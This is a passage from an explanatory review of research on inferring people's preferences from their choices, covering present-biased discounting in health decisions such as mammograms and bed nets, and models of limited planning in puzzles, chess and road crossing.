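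The scores also leave out how common each kind of person is. Suppose an observer thinks that one person in ten wouldn't know about the nearer shop and one in three is naive. Multiplying these rates by the original figures gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the false belief and 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.09 for temptation, so temptation now scores higher. When participants wrote their explanations, they could draw on their own sense of how often people overlook a shop or give in to a donut. The model's scores include no such estimate, so a match between them and the participants' answers is hard to interpret.

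### A majority of 27 to 23

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged whether the person preferred the cafe or the donut shop. Twenty-seven (54%) chose the cafe and 23 (46%) chose the donut shop. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's probability of 0.59 for the cafe and conclude that most participants agreed with the model.

The reported 95% interval is plus or minus 7 percentage points, from 47% to 61%, which includes one half, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. The interval also looks too narrow. For 27 people out of 50, the usual formula gives about plus or minus 14 points, and 7 is roughly one standard error. If all 50 had tossed coins, the cafe would have got at least 27 votes about a third of the time.

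The 54% and 0.59 also measure different things. The 54% is the share of participants who gave an answer, while 0.59 is the probability the model assigns to that answer. If every participant had assigned it the same probability and chosen the more likely preference, all 50 would have chosen the cafe.

The result is some evidence that observers do not simply count choices. If they took whatever a person chooses most often to be what she values most, nearly all of them should have picked donuts, and about half did not. But we can't tell why from their answers. Evans and colleagues suggest that participants saw the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, since people in the first two experiments had explained the same walk that way. In the second experiment, however, temptation was a less common explanation than false belief or preference. A participant could also have reasoned, without thinking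 about temptation, that anyone who walks that far for a meal must like it very much.

### Human judges as the yardstick

Kumar says the researchers assumed that human judgements were a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, because preference-learning programs were still primitive. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. There are reasons to accept the assumption for a walk to lunch, since people spend their lives working out what their friends and relatives want and often find out later whether they were right.

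The participants had information that the model lacked. The model gives the donut shop an immediate utility and a delayed one, but before it processes the walk, it doesn't treat donuts as more tempting than vegetables. The participants could read the restaurants' names and knew that people often eat donuts and regret it, so they might have favoured the cafe whatever the route looked like. An experimenter could test how much the route matters by keeping the walks and replacing the names with ones that have no such reputation. If people still inferred temptation, they would be using the same evidence as the model.

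Observers may also share a mistake. Someone who thinks everybody should eat vegetables may be too quick to decide that a woman who eats donuts on two days out of three really wants the cafe. Evans and colleagues hope that programs that infer preferences could help people overcome their biases. The mistake would then do more harm, because a program that made it might steer the woman away from the lunch she prefers.

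Participants could explain either walk by saying that the person wanted a change from her earlier lunches. The model gives each restaurant a fixed utility that doesn't depend on what she ate before, so it would have to explain a change of restaurant by something else, such as noise or temptation. In another chapter of his thesis, Evans considers preferences of this general kind, where the value of one good depends on which others a person has. He compares that method with empirical data in two applications.

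Evans and colleagues call the work a first step. They want to apply the method to more realistic situations and find a standard other than human inferences for judging its results. According to Kumar's summary, the project originally planned to run the programs on real-world data and compare their conclusions with people's judgements about their own preferences. That would test the inferences on real people's choices, which none of the three experiments does.

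People's own reports would need checking as well. Evans and colleagues note that people act on preferences they can't report in numbers, as when they plan the details of a holiday, which is one reason to learn from behaviour. A diner can probably say whether she wishes she had gone to the cafe, but not that its later benefit was 20 and her k was 1. In his thesis, Evans also distinguishes a person's actual preferences from informed ones. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may have wanted to go there when she set out, but would have gone elsewhere if she had known it was closed. A test against self-reports would have to specify which of these preferences the program is meant to recover.

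## Present bias in real decisions: mammograms and bed nets

Economists have taken models closely related to those of Alice and Beth and fitted them to real health decisions, such as whether to have a mammogram or buy a mosquito net. These models use β–δ discounting, in which a lower β means a stronger present bias.

### Softmax without mistakes

Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice models. The choice is discrete because the person picks from a short list of options, and dynamic because it affects what happens to her later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with its counterpart in machine learning. The two fields began separately and arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

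In the economists' version, the person always takes the option that is best for her, but the researcher can see only part of what makes it best. The rest is a passing influence on each option, ε(a), such as a headache or a free afternoon. She takes the action with the highest value of

EU(s, a) + ε(a)

Suppose these influences are independent across options and occasions and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. To a researcher who can't see them, she then chooses each action with probability

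P(a | s) ∝ exp(EU(s, a) / σ)

where σ measures how much the influences vary. This is softmax choice with α = 1/σ.

The formula is the same as in inverse planning, but economists interpret it differently. If a woman who usually eats at the cafe has donuts one day, that would count as a small error in the earlier sections. An economist would assume she had a reason that nobody recorded. Her choices can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same probabilities, but the two differ on whether she would have been better off at the cafe.

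The two fields also use the results differently. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under an untried policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The researchers inferred what drivers valued, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Machine learning researchers usually aim to train a system to act as people would want. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

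Both fields normally assume that people maximise expected utility and discount consistently. The studies of mammograms and bed nets drop the second assumption.

### Unpleasant or far away

Suppose 30% of a group of women have a mammogram when it is due. The test is unpleasant today and brings a benefit later, which we'll put at 2. With α = 1, the logarithm of the odds that a woman goes is

utility of the test today + βδ × later benefit

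For a share of 30%, this has to equal −0.85. The table gives three descriptions of the women that meet this condition, and what each predicts if the later benefit rises to 3 or if a clinic makes the visit better by 1 on the day.

| βδ | Utility of the test today | Share who go now | Share if the later benefit rises by 1 | Share if the visit improves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.65 | 30% | 51% | 54% |
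| 0.5 | −1.85 | 30% | 41% | 54% |
| 0.1 | −1.05 | 30% | 32% | 54% |

The women may be patient and find the mammogram very unpleasant, or they may find it only mildly unpleasant and care little about the future. A planner needs to know which is true to predict whether better treatment would bring more women in, but not to predict whether a nicer clinic would help.

More data of the same kind won't help identify β and δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces all the choice probabilities, once the researcher has fixed the utility of one option at zero. The proof starts from the last decision, where the shares choosing each option determine the utilities because no later decision affects the choice. Those utilities and the assumed β and δ determine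 the value of the future at the previous decision. Subtracting it from the total values implied by the choice shares there leaves that decision's utilities. Repeating this step back to the first decision gives the remaining utilities, whatever β and δ the researcher assumed.

Economists had already proved this for people who discount exponentially. Many methods therefore don't infer discounting. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) lets the utility function take almost any form but treats the discount factor as known.

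### A variable that changes only the future

A researcher can distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well by using a variable that changes a person's prospects but is assumed not to change how she feels about the options today. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the variable from today's utility.

Suppose a second group of women has a higher risk of breast cancer, so the test brings them a later benefit of 3. They find the test as unpleasant as the first group does, and 41% of them go. The log odds of going are −0.35 in this group and −0.85 in the first, a difference of 0.5. Since the groups differ only in the later benefit, by 1, βδ must be 0.5. The utility of the test today is then −1.85.

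The calculation depends on the two groups disliking the test equally. If dread of the result also lowers today's utility by 0.3 for the women at higher risk, the true βδ is 0.8 and the researcher has greatly overestimated their impatience. The researcher can't detect this error from the choices, because a βδ of 0.5 with equal dislike fits them just as well.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, examined how much present bias and naivety matter in adult women's decisions about mammograms, and reported evidence of both. A woman who skips the test because she finds it too unpleasant to be worth the benefit may have good reason, but one who keeps meaning to go next month might be glad of a fixed appointment.

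Their model has three unknown discounting parameters: δ, β, and the β the woman expects her later selves to have. The last equals the true β if she is sophisticated, 1 if she is naive, and something in between if she is partially naive. They assumed she knows how her choices affect her later health, so they could take her beliefs from the recorded outcomes.

### A proof that didn't prove it

Fang and Wang claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost any data their model could produce would determine all the model's unknowns. Other economists often cited this claim, but *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) showed that the proof of it fails. The *International Economic Review*, which had published the original paper, published the comment in 2020.

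The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Each exclusion restriction adds an equation, so with four or more, the equations outnumber the unknowns. A general theorem then implies that for almost all conceivable data, no values of the unknowns satisfy every equation. But the model did produce the data, so at least one set of values must satisfy the equations. Fang and Wang concluded that only the true values do.

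The mistake is in the words "almost all". The data that the model can produce make up a vanishingly small part of all conceivable data, and the theorem allows exceptions of that size. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how many sets of values fit the data that the model can produce.

In an example from Abbring and Daljord, a model has two unknown numbers and three measurements, each equal to the sum of the two numbers. There are more equations than unknowns, and almost any three values for the measurements would contradict the model because they would differ from one another. But if all three measurements are 10, the unknown numbers could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or any other pair with that sum.

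This criticism means that Fang and Wang haven't ruled out a different mixture of impatience, naivety and dislike of the test that fits the women's choices equally well. Their mammography estimates could still be right. In 2019, Abbring and Daljord called the partially naive case an open question. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that Fang and Wang's model may be identified after all, but Abbring and colleagues' own proofs cover only sophisticated people.

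### Knowing the product but not the parts

Abbring and colleagues show that, for sophisticated people, two suitable exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs. There may be more than one pair, and the maximum number depends on how many periods or states the model has.

Even when only one pair of values for β and δ fits, estimating it from limited data is hard. Suppose one variable changes only what a woman will gain next year, another changes only what she will gain the year after, and her later choices affect neither gain. Her response to the first variable measures βδ and her response to the second measures βδ², so dividing the second response by the first gives δ. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the two responses are 0.54 and 0.486.

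Suppose the researcher measures each response with an error of up to 5%. The estimate of βδ is still good, between 0.51 and 0.57. But if the first measurement is 5% too low and the second 5% too high, β comes out at 0.52 and δ at 0.99, which describes a woman who is strongly present-biased but otherwise almost perfectly patient. If the errors go the other way, β is 0.70 and δ is 0.81, which describes a woman who has less present bias but cares less about the future in general.

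Abbring and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a three-period model, where β and δ play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. They had also applied the method to margarine purchases, but they left those results out of the 2025 version because they can no longer access the data and nobody had cleared the results for release.

Abbring and colleagues recommend basing the estimate on behaviour that is distinctive of present bias. A researcher could look for preferences that reverse as an outcome comes near, or for people who restrict their own later options with no immediate benefit, as Beth does when she takes the long way round the donut shop. They knew of no dynamic discrete choice study that had formally used such behaviour to identify discounting.

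### Buying a net and treating it again

An insecticide-treated net protects a family from malaria but has to be re-treated periodically, so researchers can observe both whether a family gets a net and whether it keeps the net treated. According to NCID, a development research centre at the University of Navarra, Alessandro Tarozzi and his colleagues used data from five districts in Odisha (formerly Orissa), an Indian state where malaria is endemic.

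A hypothetical example shows why the second decision is useful. Buying a net costs a household 3 today and brings protection worth 4.8 later. A year later, treating the net again costs 1.5 and brings further protection worth 2 afterward. All households have a δ of 1, and an inconsistent household has a β of 0.6.

When the time comes to treat the net again, an inconsistent household values the benefit at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the cost of 1.5, so it doesn't re-treat it. At the time of purchase, though, both the benefit and the cost are in the future, and the benefit of 2 outweighs the cost of 1.5. A naive household therefore expects to re-treat the net, values the purchase at −3 + 0.6 × (4.8 + 0.5) = 0.18, and buys. A sophisticated household knows that it won't re-treat the net, so it values the purchase at −3 + 0.6 × 4.8 = −0.12 and doesn't buy.

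Suppose the seller also offers a contract that obliges the household to have the net treated after a year and pay for it then. The contract is worth 0.18 to the sophisticated household, which now buys.

| Household | Buys the net alone | Treats it again by choice | Buys with the binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sophisticated | No | – | Yes |

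The naive household is indifferent between the two offers because it expects to treat the net under either offer. In this example, a researcher who sees all three decisions can tell the types apart.

A family with consistent time preferences also refuses to buy the net alone if it thinks the protection is worth only 2.4, because −3 + 2.4 + 0.5 is below zero. A researcher who assumes that the family knows the true benefit may mistake its doubt about nets for impatience. Like the Lunar Lander players, the family may be planning sensibly with a wrong idea of what its actions do.

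Rawat and Rust say this branch of economics aims to recover people's beliefs as well as their preferences and discounting. In practice, researchers often assume what those beliefs are. Abbring and colleagues, for instance, use the records to estimate the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and assume that people expect the same probabilities. With bed nets, a researcher could instead ask households how likely they think malaria is with a treated net, an untreated net and no net, and use their answers in the model.

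These answers could also serve as the variable that distinguishes between explanations that fit the same choices. If two households face the same price but expect different amounts of protection, comparing their purchases shows how much weight they give the future. This works only if expectations are unrelated to how much a household dislikes paying or sleeping under a net. *Time Inconsistency, Expectations and Technology Adoption* (Mahajan and Tarozzi, 2011), an early version of the bed-net study, combined the field data with information collected specifically for this purpose.

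### Two households in three

A later version, *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2020), estimated that about two-thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent. Both the naive and the sophisticated households were considerably present-biased.

They also used the model to estimate what households would have done without present bias. Households would have invested more in nets, and failing to do so cost them about four times the price of a net, or about $20 if a net cost $5. A government that took each refusal as a sign that the family didn't value the net would miss this loss. The figure assumes that a household's real interests are the ones it has when it plans ahead, and that the temptation to put off paying doesn't count.

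The evidence for present bias is stronger for households that know about their bias than for those that don't fully recognize it. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data would determine the share of each type in the population and the preferences of consistent and sophisticated households. For fully or partly naive households, the data only narrow the preferences down to a range. Abbring and colleagues describe a 2019 version of the paper as proving that the data give a single answer for partly naive people too, so the result in the 2020 version seems weaker.

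Lack of cash is a competing explanation for not buying a net. Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues (2014), in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria*, report on a large randomised trial in Orissa, apparently the source of the same data. When households could buy nets with a small loan, 52% did, although the price was relatively high. Tarozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that a lack of cash had kept earlier sales low.

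But a loan also moves the payment into the future, where a present-biased household gives it less weight. In the example above, the sophisticated household refuses to pay 3 today. If it can pay the 3 later, the purchase is worth 0.6 × (4.8 − 3) = 1.08, so it buys. High sales on credit therefore fit both explanations. A shortage of money can also look like a change of mind, for example when a family that meant to treat its net again can't afford to because of an unexpected bill that week.

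### Asking the same person twice

An experimenter can measure present bias more directly by asking someone to make the same decision at two different times. Suppose he divides $100 between this Friday and the Friday after. If he decides on Monday, β applies to both payments and cancels out, but if he decides on Friday, β lowers only the value of the second payment. If nothing else about his situation has changed, any difference between his two answers comes from β.

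Cheung, Tymula and Wang compared decisions about food and money. Participants took 7% more money on the day of the earlier payment when they decided that day than when they decided in advance. For food, the difference was 4.2%.

Converting these percentages into β requires an assumption about utility, so even this direct measurement doesn't completely separate discounting from utility. Suppose that δ is 1, waiting earns no interest, and a person who decides in advance splits the $100 equally. If he takes 7% more on the day, he takes $53.50. His β is then 0.87 if the utility of money is its logarithm, and 0.93 if it is the square root, in which case extra money loses its value more slowly. For food, the same two assumptions give 0.92 and 0.96.

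The experimenter can also test whether he is naive by asking him on Monday to predict what he will choose on Friday. A naive person predicts $50 and a sophisticated one $53.50. Because this difference is small, the experimenter would need many participants or many decisions to tell the two apart.

The measured bias also depends on how the experiment is designed. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks, choosing either two days in advance or just before the work began. He found much stronger present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. In many experiments, no single choice is certain to take effect, because the researcher carries out only one of each participant's choices, picked at random. If Reddinger's result holds up, such experiments understate present bias in everyday choices, such as whether to eat a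 donut that is in front of you.

Cheung and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between a person's time preferences for food and for money. The money measure better predicted participants' body mass index, drinking, smoking and academic performance, though we might expect the food measure to be the better guide to health. Cheung and colleagues also suggest that some careful studies find no present bias for money because their participants had higher incomes and fewer problems with self-control. A program that took its β from one of those studies could conclude that poorer households don't want a bed net when they keep putting off buying one.

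## Planning only part of the way: locked doors, chess and road crossings

A household that puts off treating its bed net weighs the cost differently once the bill arrives. People can also fail when they know all the facts and their preferences stay the same, because they act before thinking the plan through. For example, someone who locks himself out of his house knew the door would lock and never wanted to be locked out.

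Two of the studies below use a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, which may be behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a player who uses one on the wrong door may never reach the gem she wants.

In an illustrative case, a player has one key. The yellow gem lies in the open, and the red gem lies behind two doors, one after the other. A third door leads to a cupboard with two more keys. The player could open the cupboard first and then get through both doors to the red gem. Instead, she uses her key on the first of the two doors and gets stuck at the second.

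Suppose the gem she wants is worth 50 to her, and each step subtracts 1. If she wants the red gem, going via the cupboard takes 20 steps and leaves her with 30, while opening the red door leaves her with 0 at best. With α = 1, softmax choice gives that mistake a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. If she wants the yellow gem, opening the red door adds only 4 steps and has a probability of 0.018. An observer who assumes perfect planning with some noise therefore concludes, with odds of about 200 billion to 1, that she wanted the yellow gem. Even with α = 0.1, the odds favour the yellow gem by about 8 to 1.

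Now suppose the observer thinks that three in ten people who want the red gem plan only as far as the next door, and open it because that brings them closer to the gem. The same move then favours the red gem by about 17 to 1, so the observer needs a model of how people search for a plan.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The simplest such model gives the person a horizon, a limit on how far ahead they look. Evans and Goodman's 2015 workshop paper, which includes the example of the friend who promises to help, also covered short-sighted agents. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier models of this kind as giving zero reward to everything beyond some point in the future.

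A horizon works like a discount function that gives full weight to near outcomes and none to later ones. Like hyperbolic discounting, it can make a person change her plans, but she may switch to a better option rather than a worse one. Suppose she looks three steps ahead and sees a snack worth 5, but not a meal worth 20 that is four steps away. She sets off for the snack. If her first step also brings her closer to the meal, she then sees it and switches. Alice instead set out for the better meal and gave in to the nearer one.

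A strict horizon doesn't work well in the gem puzzle, where only the gem has value. If the gem is more than three steps away, a player who looks only three steps ahead has no reason to prefer any direction and would wander at random. Real players pick up keys and head roughly towards the gem long before they have worked out the whole route.

### Search a little, act, then search again

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the player has a rough idea of how far away the goal is. Their model uses A*, a standard search method in AI, which builds a plan by exploring the states that the player could reach. It gives each state s a score:

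f(s) = cost of reaching s + estimated distance from s to the goal

Ordinary A* always continues from the state with the lowest score. In the model, the player continues from a state with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

where a higher γ makes the search more random. With γ = 0.1, the value the researchers used for most simulated players, she almost never continues from a state that looks one step worse than the best. With two such states and γ = 0.5, she does so about one time in eight.

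The distance estimate causes many of her mistakes. In the gem puzzle, it counts the squares between the player and the gem but ignores the doors, so the square just past the first red door looks promising even though she will have no key for the second.

She also stops searching before she has a complete plan. She may give up after exploring any state, so the number of states she explores is random. With the researchers' usual settings, she explores 38 on average, and very short and very long searches are rare. When the search stops, she walks to the last state it reached, and she searches again only when she gets there or if something unexpected happens on the way. If a search ends just past the first red door, she opens the door, uses up her key, and finds out in the next search that she is stuck.

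The randomness here is in the search, unlike in the softmax models. Once the player has a partial plan, she follows it exactly, so a few steps in one direction can be strong evidence for a particular plan and goal.

### Inferring the plan along with the goal

To reverse this model exactly, a program would have to consider every partial plan the player might have made, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead use a sample of hypotheses, called particles, each containing one possible goal and the plan that a player with that goal might have made so far.

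Whenever the player acts, the program checks whether each particle's plan covers that step. If a plan has run out, the program extends it by running the noisy search from that point. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation under that plan. The probability that the player wants the red gem is the share of the total weight on particles with that goal.

Suppose the program starts with ten particles for each gem, and only three particles, all for the red gem, contain a plan to open the first red door. When the player opens that door, those three get nearly all the weight. The program can then copy the high-weight particles and drop the low-weight ones. It can also bring back a goal it dropped earlier, or revise a plan from the point where the player departed from it.

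Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning first works out what a perfect planner would do for every possible goal, whereas this program extends partial plans only as needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two on four tasks: driving a taxi passenger to a destination, the gem puzzle, spelling a word with lettered blocks, and attacking computer servers. The perfect-planning model needed too much computation for most of these tasks, so they also tested a version that received the observed routes in advance and focused its calculations on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per step.

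| Task and number of goals | Partial planning | Perfect planning | Perfect planning, routes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words, 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks, 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The perfect-planning model's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, because its calculation hadn't finished. They show how much computation perfect planning takes, but are little evidence of whether it is a good model of people. The last column, where the model is given the routes in advance, is a better test of that, although this would be impossible in practice. That version did slightly to moderately better than the partial-planning model at this late stage. But after only a quarter of the actions, the partial-planning model was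 ahead in three of the four tasks, including the gem puzzle, where it scored 74% against 44%.

These tests also favoured the partial-planning model, because the researchers used it to generate the imperfect routes. When the simulated players explored about 8 states per search instead of 38, accuracy in the gem puzzle fell from 73% to 53%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the players' behaviour, since the goals of someone who acts nearly at random are hard to infer with any model.

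They also collected 30 routes from each of five people. After three-quarters of the actions, the program identified the right goal in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in the word task. Unlike in the food-truck studies, real people produced this behaviour and the researchers knew their goals. But the group was very small, and these figures don't show how well a perfect-planning model would have done on the same routes.

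In a separate pilot study, eight observers watched ten routes through the gem puzzle, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the player wanted. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the perfect-planning model given the routes. On one route, the player picked up a key, seemed to be heading for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. Observers switched their guess to the blue gem, but the softmax model still gave the yellow gem a high probability because it treats backtracking as ordinary noise.

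The program chooses from a fixed list of goals that someone has to write. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a vision-language model proposes the goals instead, after seeing one to three demonstrations of a household task. A planner then scores each proposed goal by how sensible the demonstrations would be for someone with that goal. A robot using the highest-scoring goal succeeded more often in new scenes than robots using a vision-language model without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. Success in a new scene is a useful check on the inferred goal, but a person demonstrating a task to a robot probably makes fewer planning errors than someone solving a new puzzle.

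### Wrong goals, wrong plans and slips

Someone who turns back for her keys one step out of the house probably just moved too soon, but if she turns back at the bus stop, she probably forgot to plan for the keys. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues use this example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* to distinguish mistaken actions from mistaken plans. They extend Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model so that at each step the player has a small chance of doing something she didn't intend. They also add mistaken goals, as when someone who wants to spell "fiery" has "firey" in mind for a while.

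In the first experiment, 18 participants (after exclusions) watched 16 animations of the gem puzzle. Some players took efficient routes, some made a few wrong moves, some had to go back for keys, and some made their gem impossible to reach. The animations paused at certain points, and participants chose the gem or gems the player most likely wanted. They earned more money when their answers gave the true goal a higher probability.

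One animation resembles the example at the start of this section. As soon as the player used the key on the first door to the red gem, participants concluded that she wanted that gem, even though they knew she could no longer reach it. The partial-planning model did the same. The softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured the yellow one, because she could reach it without a key.

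In the second experiment, 27 people watched players stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), the longer version of the paper, describes a player who stacked "paer". Participants recognised this as a misspelling of "pear", and the full model also inferred that "pear" was the intended word. The softmax model gave more probability to "reap", because the player could get from "paer" to "reap" in fewer moves.

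The full model's overall correlation with participants' judgements was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.89 in the second. Alanqary and colleagues fitted the models' settings separately for each animation to get these figures, which may make the more flexible model look better than it is. The longer version used the same settings for all the animations in an experiment, and the full model still correlated best overall.

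When players in the gem puzzle only made slips, models that allowed for action errors alone matched people slightly better than the limited-planning model did. In the word task, the softmax model also did well on planning mistakes, perhaps because players could undo most of them in one or two moves, and such a short detour looks much like a slip. Accounting for limited planning matters most when the player goes a long way wrong or can't undo the mistake.

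The researchers designed these routes to contain particular mistakes, so the results don't show how often people make each kind. A program that helped people would also need those frequencies to infer whether someone standing at the wrong door had planned badly or changed her mind.

### One number for thinking effort

A man in a maze can go to a blue star or an orange star. When both are easy to find, he goes to the orange one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and he goes to the blue one. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a case like this to show a limit of softmax, which depends only on how good each route is. That is the same in both mazes, so softmax can't explain why he chose differently. If he can plan only a limited distance ahead, both choices fit a preference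 for the orange star.

Jacob and colleagues describe this limit with one number, the budget b, which says how long the person runs some planning method. He draws a new budget for each decision, and the program infers how often he uses each one:

P(a | s) = sum over b of P(b | person) × P(a | s, b)

The last term is the probability that someone with these utilities and budget b would choose action a.

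Suppose he goes to the blue star with probability 0.9 when he plans 5 steps ahead and 0.1 when he plans 20 steps ahead. If he goes to the blue star in seven of ten such mazes, the best estimate is that he plans only 5 steps ahead 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. This calculation takes his preference for the orange star as given. In general, the program has to infer the utilities and the planning budgets (the number of steps he plans ahead) together, because a person who prefers the blue star might make the same choices. A later section covers how to choose tasks that reveal planning depth.

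Trying every budget could take a very long time, but many planning methods can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead first produces the results for 1 to 19 steps, so the program gets the predictions for all the smaller budgets from one search.

Jacob and colleagues tested the approach in three settings. The first was a set of mazes with five exits of different values, where simulated agents planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The second was nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The budget in this game is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the listener will understand her. The third was chess, where the budget is the number of positions a player examines.

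The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. In the colour game, the program predicts which colour the speaker meant, and in the other two it predicts the next move.

| Setting | No planning | Same budget for everyone | Other fitted model | Inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, by skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Chess, by player rating | 42.1 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

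The other fitted model uses softmax noise in the first two settings. In chess, it varies how much the player's search relies on first impressions of which moves are good. The large improvement comes from the simulated agents, which plan exactly as the method assumes. The other models are also weak in the mazes, where guessing one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time. With real people, the gains are tiny. When the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty, the inferred budgets did slightly worse than softmax noise (82.7% against 83.5%).

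The budgets themselves are more informative. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. People presumably think further ahead when they have more time, so the rise with time supports the idea that the budget measures planning. In the colour game, the program inferred that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and that speakers in the least successful pairs never did.

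The evidence is weaker for preference inference. In chess, the researchers assumed that both players want to win. They also learned how good each position is from a separate set of about 6 million moves before fitting the budgets, so the program didn't have to separate what a player wanted from how well he planned. In the mazes, it did. It recovered the planning depths almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from its estimates of how much the planner valued each exit.

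### Looking further ahead in some places than in others

A pedestrian may think only about the next car while she is on the road, and look further ahead when she reaches the pavement. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a utility function together with a planning depth that can change from moment to moment.

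They used data from two simulated road tasks. In the first, 52 people crossed roads within a 30-second limit, and their score rewarded progress and penalised collisions. In the second, from an earlier study, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and scored more for going faster. Participants had to act in real time, which limited how long they could plan.

Kim and colleagues started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two programs against each other. One distinguishes people's moves from those of a simulated player, partly by using a utility function. The other controls the simulated player and learns to maximize that utility. As the simulated player's moves become harder to tell from people's, the utility function should get closer to one that explains what people do.

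In the new version, several simulated players share one utility function but have different planning depths. For road crossing, they add up utilities over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. On the highway, they look 12 to 24 steps ahead, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each player also learns a rough estimate of the value of what comes after that, so it has no strict horizon. Once the utility function and the players are fixed, another program learns how much weight to give each planning depth in each situation. The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average of the players' probabilities for that action.

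The researchers tested the result on road layouts and traffic scenarios left out of training. The table shows how often people took the action that each method rated most probable.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no depth limit | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth for everyone | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth weights fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth weights vary with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
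| Direct imitation, no utility function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting the planning depth improves the predictions, and letting it vary improves them further. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In the Google Maps study from the previous section, which Kim and colleagues cite, planning ten steps ahead predicted people's routes at least as well as planning without a limit.

Better predictions don't show that the utility function is right. Direct imitation made the best predictions in both tasks without inferring any utilities. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also reached 0.794. The two methods with several weighted depths use the same simulated players, trained on the same utility function, so the improvement from 0.617 to 0.647 comes entirely from a better description of how people plan.

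The new planning assumptions also changed the inferred utilities only moderately. The new utilities correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two runs of the new method agreed with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Both methods may have found something real about the participants, or they may share a mistake.

The method partly separates what people want from what they do. The inferred utilities favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten combinations of position on the road and distance to a car. Participants stood still more often than they walked forward in six of the ten, and the combined model did so in four. If preferences were inferred directly from the most frequent action, participants would appear to prefer standing still in the six combinations where they did it more often.

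Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. In the road-crossing task, planning depth varied less in more anxious people (correlation −0.30, p = 0.033), but the link weakened and was no longer significant after adjusting for task scores (−0.23, p = 0.108). With the same adjustment, more impulsive people changed their depth more when near a vehicle, clearly on the highway (p = 0.003) and less clearly in road crossing (p = 0.080). The highway measure differed a lot between training runs, so even the highway result needs repeating. The researchers call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure. If the depth didn't fall when people had less time to think, it would probably be measuring something other than foresight.

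### Planning without noticing the ice

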